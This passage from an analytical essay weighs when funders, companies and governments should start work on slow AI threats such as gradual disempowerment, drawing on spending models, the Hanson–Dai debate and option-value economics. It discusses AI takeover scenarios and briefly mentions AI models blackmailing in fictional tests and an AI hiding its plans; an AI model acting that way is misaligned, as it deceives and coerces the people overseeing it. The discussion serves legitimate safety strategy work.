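change in research = research spending^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = influence spending^0.2 × existing influence^0.3 × ease of gaining influence − 25% of existing influence

Spending in a hurry is inefficient because the exponents are below 1. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence also becomes harder to gain as more groups compete for it.

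Research and influence together determine how prepared people are. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the steep middle part. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success across all possible AGI arrival dates. The search discounts later success by 2% a year, mainly because another catastrophe might come first.

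Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. The table gives the average yearly spending they recommended for 2022 to 2030, with a range where their article gives more than one figure. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

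| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

Timelines matter most when the problem is hard. If AGI is likely by 2030, a funder has to spend quickly to achieve anything. If it is likely to come in 2050, the funder can save until there is enough money to reach the point where extra spending helps most. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), found that a funder who wrongly expected AGI at a medium distance could do 40% better by switching to the plan for short timelines. Correcting the opposite mistake gained only 20%.

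When Cook also let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, still above what funders were spending but far below 35%.

Those inputs are now out of date. Cook spent "at least five minutes" on each estimate, and sometimes only that. The default timeline used a 2040 median from the forecasting site Metaculus. The funder started with $4 billion, based partly on the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt less than three weeks after the article appeared. In the model, a funder with less money should spend more slowly, while shorter timelines mean it should spend faster. The model would have to be run again to show exactly how the two changes balance out. The 2030 column is now closer to the forecasts of people such as Kokotajlo, and the 2040 column is closer to Ord's.

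The model may also understate nearsightedness. Cook guessed that only 1% to 30% of research on large language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050, whereas a loss of 3% a year from 2022 would leave 43%. Research on other subjects might stay useful for longer, but a faster loss would strengthen the case for saving when timelines are long.

Cook and Corlouer's alternative model is closer to Ord's argument. It separates things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from immediate work that soon loses its value, such as applying safety methods to current AI systems. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder should spend only about 3% of this growing capacity a year on immediate work, compared with 5% to 10% if the median is 2030. Spending peaks after AGI's most likely arrival date, because capacity is still growing faster than the chance of a later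 arrival is falling. In the comments on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader found this counterintuitive enough to wonder whether it discredited the model. The plan does look risky for anyone who thinks early AI is especially dangerous.

Cook and Corlouer considered the lack of research by outsiders their biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. This is a serious gap for slow threats, because the main reason to wait is that others might do the work later.

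### When waiting makes research more productive

A more recent model, in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), deals with AI companies instead of funders. Gan, an economist, asks when a company should stop improving its AI for a year and move the computing power to safety research. The model uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, in which going from the automated coder to AI that beats top experts without a pause takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

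Starting the pause later could help because more advanced AI might make safety research more productive, and because early findings might stop applying as AI changes. These reasons resemble nearsightedness. Gan tested them both.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk removed by starting at once | Risk removed by starting in the best month |
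|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when later research is more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, it removes only three more percentage points of risk, because leaving people unprotected in the months before a later pause cancels most of the benefit of better research.

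These results come from assumptions about a fast takeoff, so the comparison applies to slow threats but the percentages don't. If a slow threat does no irreversible damage for ten years, waiting for better research does little harm. But if each year of relying on AI makes it harder to go back, the early years are like Gan's unprotected months.

The strongest recent case for waiting is about money. In the July 2026 Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that large donors should do most of their spending during the intelligence explosion, when AI would be improving extremely fast. By then, their investments might have grown 10 to 100 times, and AI could do work that organisations now struggle to hire people for. The case is much weaker for small donors.

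Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors give away about 5% of their current budgets before the end of 2029. She thinks it should be 30% to 50%, partly because other donors also own shares in AI companies. In her example, a billion dollars might be half of this year's giving. If a donor invested it instead and everyone's investments grew tenfold, the resulting $10 billion could be only 1% of annual giving by then.

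MacAskill's plan depends on how much of the work a large workforce could do at once. By Cook's numbers, if research grows with spending to the power 0.3, doing five years of steady research in one year costs about 43 times as much in total. A hundredfold return on savings would cover that, but a tenfold return wouldn't. If AI workers made hurried spending much more efficient, raising the exponent to 0.6, the same research would cost only about three times as much, and saving would look far better.

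### When many later workers can't replace a few early ones

Serial depth was the factor Ord was least sure about. He pointed to *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, while a hundred form 4,950. Some tasks also can't be divided.

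The training problem is most serious near the deadline. Suppose 20 experienced people take on 40 newcomers, each of whom needs six months of training that takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The team loses four person-years of work during the training, then gains 40 every year, so it breaks even about seven months after the newcomers start. With six months left, hiring them reduces the total work done, but with two years left it adds 56 person-years to the 40 that the original team would have done alone.

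This fits Ord's remark that the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. Those examples are evidence for starting some work before the final year, but not for starting 20 years early.

Steps that take a fixed amount of calendar time are a different problem. Ignoring the costs of training and coordination:

time needed = time for the fixed steps + divisible work ÷ number of people

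A project with three years of fixed steps and 200 person-years of divisible work would take ten people 23 years, a hundred people five years, and a thousand people 3.2 years. A hundred people who start five years before the deadline can therefore replace ten who started 18 years earlier. With only two years left, no number of people could finish, because the fixed steps alone take three.

Much of the work on slow threats can be split among many people. A large team could survey hospitals in 50 countries at once, or check thousands of company reports for signs that managers no longer overrule their AI systems. But even a large team couldn't collect five years of data in one year, or make an election come sooner. People also need time to see whether an institution deserves their trust.

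Research falls somewhere in between, because the next question often depends on the last answer. Extra people can sometimes shorten the wait by preparing for several answers at once. If an experiment has three possible results, three teams can each start on the next step for a different one. Two teams will have wasted their effort, but the project moves faster. This works less well when each step has many possible outcomes, or when researchers don't yet know what the question is.

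Cook and Corlouer tried making research more expensive as it accumulated, as might happen if progress came to depend on a few problems that only a few people could solve. They also tried making it cheaper as it accumulated, as might happen if researchers learned to split problems into parts. To their surprise, the best plan in both cases was to spend faster. Their test changed the cost of research but set no minimum time for any step, so it covers only part of what Ord meant.

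Gan's model sets a firmer limit on how much safety research can be sped up. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning about safety needs no computing power of its own and might come from watching AI in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of computing power, so giving safety research 20 times its usual share makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. If that is roughly right, a company that neglects safety for five years can't catch up in one, whatever it spends. But Gan chose these figures as an illustration, and nobody has measured the true ones.

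Carol N argues that charities and research groups also need calendar time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and earn legitimacy with outsiders, while donors need practice to give away large sums well. MacAskill said in the podcast that his own argument might fail if expanding philanthropy depends on a sequence of real-world lessons that no amount of thinking can speed up. Giving some money now is a sensible precaution because it creates organisations that could use much larger sums later.

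### What to start now against a slow threat

The case for starting early is strongest for measurement. Researchers can improve a theory of gradual disempowerment at any time, but in 2032 they won't be able to test how long a bank could have run without AI in 2026. Without that baseline, it will be harder to tell whether dependence on AI is growing. Even a crude measure is therefore worth starting now, as long as researchers keep using it after they invent a better one.

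Building institutions involves fixed steps and political deadlines. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, because politicians are still forming their positions on AI. That is a campaigner's opinion, and unemployment or a serious accident could create better opportunities later. But a government will respond faster to such events if it already has an agency with expert staff and the legal power to demand information. The agency's detailed rules can wait until people know which uses of AI cause the most trouble.

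Technical fixes usually benefit most from waiting, since they depend on what AI systems turn out to be like, but this is less true when the deadline may be close. Because AGI might arrive before 2030, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for AI developers, focuses on methods they can use in current AI systems and excludes more foundational research. That focus suits work on preventing an early takeover. For a slow threat with a late point of no return, foundational research is often the better technical work to begin now, since it may take many steps and should remain useful after any particular AI system is replaced.

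| Kind of work | Does it lose or gain value by waiting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Loses | It sets the direction for all later work, and a few people can make a start. |
| Measurement | Loses most | Nobody can collect today's baseline later, and trends take years to appear. |
| Training people | Loses, if there is time for the training to pay off | Training takes years, but skilled people can switch to whichever problem proves most important. |
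| Institutions | Creating them loses; writing their detailed rules gains | Laws, hiring and public trust take time, while good rules depend on how people use AI. |
| Technical fixes for particular AI systems | Gains, unless the point of no return is near | The systems will change, and later researchers will have better tools. |
| Foundational technical research | Loses if it has many steps that must follow one another | Extra people can't fully make up for a late start, and the results should stay useful for longer. |

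## Can a threat that gives warning be left until the warning comes?

Technical fixes for a slow threat are usually better developed later, when researchers will know what the AI systems are like. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the same is true of nearly all work on AI risk. He expects AI to cause small, visible problems before it causes large ones, and he would postpone most of the work until those problems appear. This could justify leaving many slow threats to later researchers, if a warning comes before the point of no return and people act on it in time.

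### Hanson's case for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson gave two reasons to postpone work on almost any problem. People will know more about it later, and they will have more resources if they save them. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he applied this to donors, who can pay for far more analysis later if they invest their money now instead of spending it on analysis. Anyone who wants to start early therefore has to explain the special advantage of early work.

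Hanson used car crashes to explain why he doubts there is one. Each crash harms only a few people, so engineers can learn from real crashes how to make cars safer. Engineers sometimes prevent failures nobody has seen, for example by asking what would happen if any two parts of a nuclear plant broke at once. But they need a detailed design for this, and nobody has one for the AI systems of the distant future. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction.

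He also expects ordinary institutions to cope. Large firms and governments are already far more capable than any one person, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to the right places, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a company or an army might stop obeying its owners, but owners already face that danger from human managers and generals. Hanson would rely on liability insurance for accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a driverless car hitting someone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species.

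Hanson argues that liability could help even though nobody can sue after human extinction, because such a disaster would have many near misses, such as an AI caught trying to hide its plans, and courts could hold firms liable for those. Liability for near misses seems more promising for a takeover than for gradual disempowerment. A firm that replaces its staff with AI may do nothing that a court would recognise as harm, even if thousands of firms doing so leave people with little influence.

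In 2017 Hanson named two beliefs that would justify a large early effort. One is that AI could take off suddenly in a single place, which he and others call *foom*. In this scenario, a small project would find a big improvement, use it to find more, and within hours to months become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. People would have no small failures to learn from and would not know when it was coming, so they would have to prepare in advance. The other belief is that the present generation should keep control of all later ones, including generations of AI. Hanson thought this would be very hard and wasn't sure it was worth attempting, because every generation so far has lost control to the next.

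Hanson considered foom unlikely because most innovation comes in many small steps. The size of the steps also affects how soon AI might arrive. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could happen at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is 0.5%, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify doing something. If it depends on thousands of small improvements and people have made only half of them, the chance is close to zero. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

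Even then, Hanson didn't recommend ignoring AI. He wanted some people to keep asking whether it was time to start, and thought 10 to 100 people could do all the abstract thinking needed in advance. Far more people than that now work on AI takeover, but perhaps only tens work on gradual disempowerment. So even someone who accepts his whole argument has little reason to take people away from gradual disempowerment.

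Hanson also worried about false alarms. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for 50 years, so people may not listen when it finally becomes practical. People could come to ignore warnings about AI for the same reason. This is a reason to be careful about public campaigns, but a much weaker reason to hold back on quiet research.

### Dai's replies and Hanson's answers

In a reply drafted in August 2017 and posted in 2019, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AI risk could be urgent even if no single project suddenly overtook the world.

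Hanson expects people to live comfortably on what they own, even if AI does most of the work. Dai doubted that property rights would survive once AI systems were much more capable than humans. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson replied that people mostly respect property because they fear punishment, and because anyone who joins in one seizure may be a victim of the next. Working adults could try to take everything pensioners own, but they don't. He argued that AI systems would have similar reasons for restraint. But European settlers enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from indigenous peoples, and AI systems could likewise protect one another's property and not ours.

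Dai also argued that safety would be hard to add late. The extra requirement that an AI share human values could make it more expensive to build and run, so safer systems would struggle to compete if cheaper ones without those values were already in use. One reader replied that companies have to make AI controllable anyway, because an uncontrollable system is useless. That incentive should lead companies to fix failures customers notice, but it is weaker for harmful goals that show up only when an AI has much more power.

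A change that is slow for AI might still be fast for people. Hanson's own forecasts support this. According to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote in 2023 that the world economy would probably go through a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. After that, it might double every few months or faster, instead of every 15 years. If it doubled every three months, it would be 256 times as large after two years, about the time a legislature might take to pass a law. Hanson conceded in Quillette that people might live through changes that would once have taken thousands of years.

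Some of the work could also take too long to leave until the warning comes. Dai thought the safest ways to align AI might require answers to hard philosophical problems, which could take a century to find. Even a clear ten-year warning would then come too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected researchers to make more progress once they could study real systems. If Dai is right, the work involves many steps that must be done in order and needs an early start, but neither had strong evidence about how long it would take.

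They also disagreed about what people can save for later. Money saved today earns interest, but putting off research doesn't produce more researchers later. Dai expected a clear warning to bring in so much money that a donor's savings would add little, while qualified people would still be scarce. Hanson answered that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people put into it, not on how long they take. He accepted that some problems take a minimum amount of time to solve but did not think AI alignment looked like one. Another reader objected that 50 mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein.

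Hanson clarified that waiting can make sense even if a threat isn't slow, as long as people get enough warning and can move resources to the problem fast enough. Dai agreed that the right time to start depends on such judgements but thought the warning signs might already have passed. Dai cited Paul Christiano, who found the work urgent without expecting foom and had given a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. Hanson called those figures crazy and said he would happily bet against them.

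The ten years aren't over, but such estimates no longer look extreme. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Hanson said in 2019 that people should wait to build a research field until shortly before they need it, leaving enough time to build it. If a field takes ten years to mature and people may need it in eight, by his rule they should already have started.

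Part of the disagreement is about values rather than timing. In Quillette, Hanson accepted that AI systems could gradually become richer than humans, who "might no longer be at the center of running our civilization". He didn't think this was clearly bad if the AI systems earned their position under the rules that decide which humans are in charge today. Someone who thinks a lasting loss of human control would be a catastrophe can agree with Hanson about how innovation works and still reject his conclusion about slow threats.

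### Why technical research and strategy may need different assumptions

If a gradual takeoff will bring more resources later, people should perhaps spend today's resources preparing for a sudden one. A reader made this point in the discussion between Dai and Hanson, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had developed it in 2014. They compared fast takeoffs, lasting days to months, with slow ones, lasting years or decades. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study the systems they needed to make safe, which might make their work several times as valuable. Concern could also spread until public support matched or exceeded support for work on climate change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before.

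They concluded that technical researchers should generally prepare for a fast takeoff. If a slow takeoff would attract 100 times as much work, and returns to work are logarithmic, then preparing for the fast one is better unless the slow one is more than 100 times as likely.

This advantage depends heavily on people responding to the warning. If there is an 80% chance that a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much work as a fast one, and a 20% chance that it brings no more, an extra year of research on the fast case is only about five times as valuable as one on the slow case. It would be 100 times as valuable if the extra work were certain.

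People who choose strategy shouldn't simply assume a fast takeoff, because their choices may affect how fast takeoff is. In an invented example, a fast takeoff carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, a slow one carries a 10% risk, and they are equally likely. A policy that lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 50% to 40% reduces the total risk from 25% to 22%. Someone who assumes that takeoff will be fast whatever anyone does would see no benefit in this policy.

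Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled on the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand, which is dangerous in a fast takeoff, so some safety researchers opposed building it. But being hard to understand might also make it harder for the system to improve itself, so a fast takeoff would be less likely. They thought slow takeoffs might be so much safer that people should perhaps prefer this kind of AI. They also warned that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI could encourage someone to build it.

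Their argument about slow takeoffs applies only partly to slow threats, because most of the extra work might go towards keeping AI obedient and little towards preserving people's influence.

### Choices that people can't undo

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered what to do when development could permanently destroy a natural area whose value was still uncertain. They found that keeping the area intact has an extra value, because people can use what they learn later only if they still have a choice. Economists call this *quasi-option value*. Claude Henry published a related result the same year. An OECD guide lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, an irreversible decision and an opportunity to learn.

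Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. The value of keeping the option open is

average result of choosing after learning − result of the choice that looks best on average now

For instance, a city can let AI take over its hospitals now or in five years. Once the human staff have left, it can't go back. After the first five years, the arrangement has a 70% chance of being worth 60 and a 30% chance of being worth −100, and by then the city will know which.

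- Choosing on the average: 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12
- Choosing after learning: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42

The option is worth 42 − 12 = 30. The city should therefore hand over its hospitals now only if the benefits in the first five years exceed 30. If it ignored the chance to learn, it would go ahead for any benefit above zero.

The city in this example delays handing over its hospitals, which is nearly the opposite of Hanson's policy of delaying work on protection. A government that delays both using AI and making rules for it keeps more of its options than one that delays only the rules.

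Protection can be irreversible too, because people can't recover money they spend on measures that turn out to be unnecessary. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines this conflict using the example of climate policy, where a country might emit less today to avoid permanent damage, or invest less in pollution control to avoid wasting money on equipment it won't need. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which pollution lasted forever. In that model, faster learning was a reason to pollute less at the start if people could recover the policy's costs, but uncertainty could be a reason to pollute either more or less if they couldn't recover all of them.

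Pindyck's own model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. In it, a regulator can end emissions by paying a fixed, unrecoverable cost, and the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Under an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the regulator would act once this harm reached a certain level. It should instead wait until the harm is γ ÷ (γ − 1) times that level, where γ is always above 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. If γ is 3, the regulator should wait until the harm is 1.5 times the ordinary level, and if γ is 1.5, until it is three times that level.

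But a late policy still works in this model, because the regulator can end all new emissions at any time. A government that has come to depend on AI might no longer be able to act at all. The model is therefore a better guide to how long to tolerate reversible harm than to how close to go to a point of no return.

The case for keeping options open also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn as time passed, whether or not they developed the land. People learn about AI partly by using it. The city could learn from other cities' hospitals, but if every city waited, none would learn much.

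*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by letting time pass, and that can never reverse an expansion. Some side effects appear only after long, widespread use, which is probably true of dependence on AI. The company may also know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which uses the latest evidence to cap how far the technology can expand in each period. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) likewise finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while learning about its dangers, usually starting slowly and speeding up.

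For a slow AI threat, a limit on how quickly AI is adopted would let people learn from some use of it without making the whole economy depend on it. A ministry might let AI make one type of decision in a few regions, keep trained staff elsewhere, and expand AI's use only if officials could still take the work back after several years. But if firms or countries without the limit gained a large advantage, political pressure to remove it could build before the evidence was available.

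### How reliable must a late response be?

In an invented example, a threat has a 30% chance of being real and, if real, would do 100 units of harm. Acting now costs 10 and is certain to prevent the harm. People could instead wait until they learn whether the threat is real. If it is, they spend 20 on a response that works with probability q, and if it isn't, they spend nothing.

cost of acting now = 10

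expected cost of waiting = 0.3 × (20 + 100 × (1 − q)) = 36 − 30q

Waiting is better only if q is above 26 ÷ 30, or about 0.87. That threshold is high, even though there is a 70% chance that acting now would waste the money. The result depends strongly on how likely the threat is.

| Chance that the threat is real | How reliable late action must be for waiting to be better |
|---|---|
| 5% | Any level, because acting now costs more than the expected harm |
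| 20% | Above 70% |
| 30% | Above 87% |
| 40% | Above 95% |
| 50% | Even perfect late action only equals acting now |

Late action succeeds only if the warning comes before the point of no return, people agree to respond, and their response works. If each has a 95% chance, given that the others go right, q is about 0.86, so waiting is slightly worse. False alarms increase the q needed to justify waiting. If one in ten harmless threats also looked real and led people to spend 20, q would have to exceed 0.91.

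Hanson's point about investment makes only a limited difference. Even if returns on savings made the later response effectively free, waiting would still make sense only if q were above two thirds, because money can't make up for a response that comes too late.

The example favours early action by assuming that it always works. If early action works with probability e, its expected cost is 10 + 30 × (1 − e), and waiting is better whenever q is greater than e − 0.13. Late action can therefore be up to 13 percentage points less reliable and still be the better choice. If early action works half the time, q only has to exceed 0.37. Nearsightedness helps Hanson's case by making early action less likely to work. If early action has less than a one-in-three chance of working, it isn't worth its cost of 10. That may be true of gradual disempowerment, for which nobody seems to have a convincing remedy.

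People could also prepare without attempting a complete solution, by spending 2 now on measurement, training and legal powers that make a later response more reliable. If this raised q from 0.6 to 0.95, the expected cost of waiting would fall from 18 to 9.5, including the 2. That is slightly better than acting now, even if acting now always works. Such preparation is most attractive when people expect a warning but doubt they could respond quickly.

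### How people have responded so far

Events since 2017 support part of Hanson's view. Several companies sell AI systems of similar ability, as he expected, and no small project has overtaken the world. But progress, though gradual, hasn't been slow. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that AI models can now complete programming tasks that would take a professional a full day.

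Companies have also fixed some problems while the problems were still small. Anthropic's work on blackmail is an example, since its researchers found the behaviour in fictional tests before it affected any real engineer. Hanson expects safety to improve this way, although models that scored well on tests didn't always behave well in other situations.

People have been worse at recognising what early signs mean. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it was more normal to dismiss language models than to take them seriously. Experts can also change their minds within weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. By the time its podcast host published a video on why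 experts' timelines had lengthened, opinion was already moving the other way.

More evidence may not bring agreement either. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes technologists and economists who still disagreed widely about AI's effects even when they had incentives to find common ground, perhaps because they started from different beliefs. A sceptic and a pessimist could see the same rise in automation and each become more confident in their own view. Hanson suggested watching ratings of how automated about 800 types of American job are. As of 2019, those ratings had changed little in 20 years, so a sudden change might be a useful signal. Yet someone who thinks workers always find new jobs might not see even a large change as a warning that humans could lose influence.

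A clear public warning hasn't always changed what companies do. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No noticeable pause followed (*The right way to regulate AI*, Oman Observer). This is weak evidence that people would ignore a more serious warning, because many people reasonably doubted that AI was dangerous yet, which is why Hanson opposed the pause. But it shows that a warning from well-known experts isn't enough when others disagree about what it means.

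Governments have acted, but it has taken them years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. California's governor vetoed a safety bill for the most advanced models in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025. In both places, the first duties aimed at developers of such models came about three years after ChatGPT's release, even though Europe's bill was already under discussion when ChatGPT was released.

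By 2026 some of the people building or forecasting AI were proposing to slow it down. Gan describes several options from the AI Futures Project, including a temporary pause and a monthly limit of perhaps 1% on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slower progress could give safety researchers another year or two. Hanson could count such proposals as evidence that concern grows as AI becomes more powerful. But the proposals protect people only once somebody puts them into practice, and outside assessors would first have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure well.

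### Warnings of sudden and slow threats

A sudden takeover could leave too little time even if everyone took the warning seriously. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a company using all its computing power for safety research would need at least 17 months to bring the final AI system below the risk limit. If it started this research only when the takeoff was half over, it would probably have to stop improving its AI for more than a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival could catch up in about a year if the leader stopped. A government that took three years to pass a law would act even later.

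If a threat could arrive suddenly, people need to respond to rising capability before they see serious harm. A legislature could pass a law now that lets officials stop a training run when AI reaches a stated level, so that it doesn't have to start from scratch during the takeoff. Waiting for a small takeover attempt would be risky, because the first attempt people notice might succeed.

A slow threat may leave enough time for new laws, but it may not produce an event that prompts anyone to pass them. If humans gradually lose influence to AI, no single hospital or ministry will have caused the loss, and each will have benefited from using AI. A response that takes three years would come too late if people recognised the danger only one year before the point of no return.

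Slow threats don't seem to attract more attention just because they last longer. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs is about whether AI will suddenly improve itself and whether to slow it down. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that the use of AI to gain economic or political power doesn't get the attention it deserves. These are two people's impressions, and attention could shift if unemployment rose or an election went badly wrong. But so far these impressions give little support to the idea that slow threats will automatically attract hundreds of times more work.

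Hanson's proposed tracking system could help if people decided in advance how to respond to its results. For example, a law might require a hospital to train more staff whenever a yearly drill showed that it couldn't run for a week without AI. Officials could still dispute the drill or repeal the law, but they wouldn't have to wait for everyone to agree that a catastrophe was under way.

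## Can gradual disempowerment be left to later researchers?

Someone who leaves a slow threat to later researchers assumes that people will still be able to act on the findings. Gradual disempowerment could make that assumption false, because people would be losing their ability to change what firms and governments do.

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, the best-known account of the threat. They argued that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved slowly and no AI system ever tried to seize power. They drew on history and theory and ran no experiments. They also published a shorter version as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

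### Why institutions might stop serving people

Economies, cultures and governments give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' need for people may matter even more. Even a dictatorship that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

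AI could remove that need. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does most of the work, most income will no longer go to workers, who will then have less to spend. A firm that keeps people in charge will struggle against rivals whose AI decides faster, works all night and costs little to copy. Expectations could speed this up. If students expect AI to take over accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

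People might get richer while being gradually disempowered. Suppose they own 99% of all assets, and AI-run organisations that answer to nobody own the other 1%. People's assets grow by 10% a year and the organisations' assets by 30%. After about 27 years, people are nearly 14 times as rich but own only about half of all assets. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses eventually outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford food.

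Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas have always spread through people, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea going without human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This did little harm, but it shows a pattern spreading partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

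Governments could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and on AI for policing, defence and administration. Human officials and soldiers can refuse an order, and a ruler who mistreats the public risks a revolt. An automated police force would remove both checks. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil money and need little from their citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong may survive a change in revenue.

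People may not be able to use one institution to protect their influence over another. For example, if voters made the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, the government would be supporting its citizens instead of depending on them, so they would have less power over it. AI companies could also use their profits to lobby against the tax. This is why "Gradual Disempowerment" treats the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as one problem.

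The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already distinguished decisive AI risks, which strike suddenly, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In Kulveit's account, there may be no shock, and the economy can boom throughout. This difference affects whether people can wait for a warning. They could see from a series of cyberattacks and bank failures that society was becoming fragile, but a boom would give them no such sign that they were losing influence.

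*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If AI stopped improving when it could help workers but not replace them, institutions would still need people. The acceleration METR measured in 2026 makes such an early stop look less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. People who lost their wages could still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. People with money would still decide which films and ideas sold. Only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and Davidson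 couldn't see why they would compete until they had all lost power if they had truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them.

Ryan Greenblatt made a similar objection on LessWrong. If AI did what its users wanted, powerful people would ask it where a proposed arrangement would lead, and reject it if it would leave them powerless. This wouldn't require much goodwill or cooperation, since shareholders and politicians already want to keep their power. Greenblatt was more worried that some of them would use AI to take power from everyone else.

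One of the paper's authors answered that most AI will work for institutions, and that leaders often serve their institution more than they direct it. If a government's AI is loyal to the state, ministers may approve whatever it proposes, much as the British monarch signs laws. If it is loyal to the president, the country is moving toward dictatorship. Ordinary people might not get much help from their own AI assistants either. The author imagined an AI that warns its user about gradual disempowerment, explains that it can't legally help weaken the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

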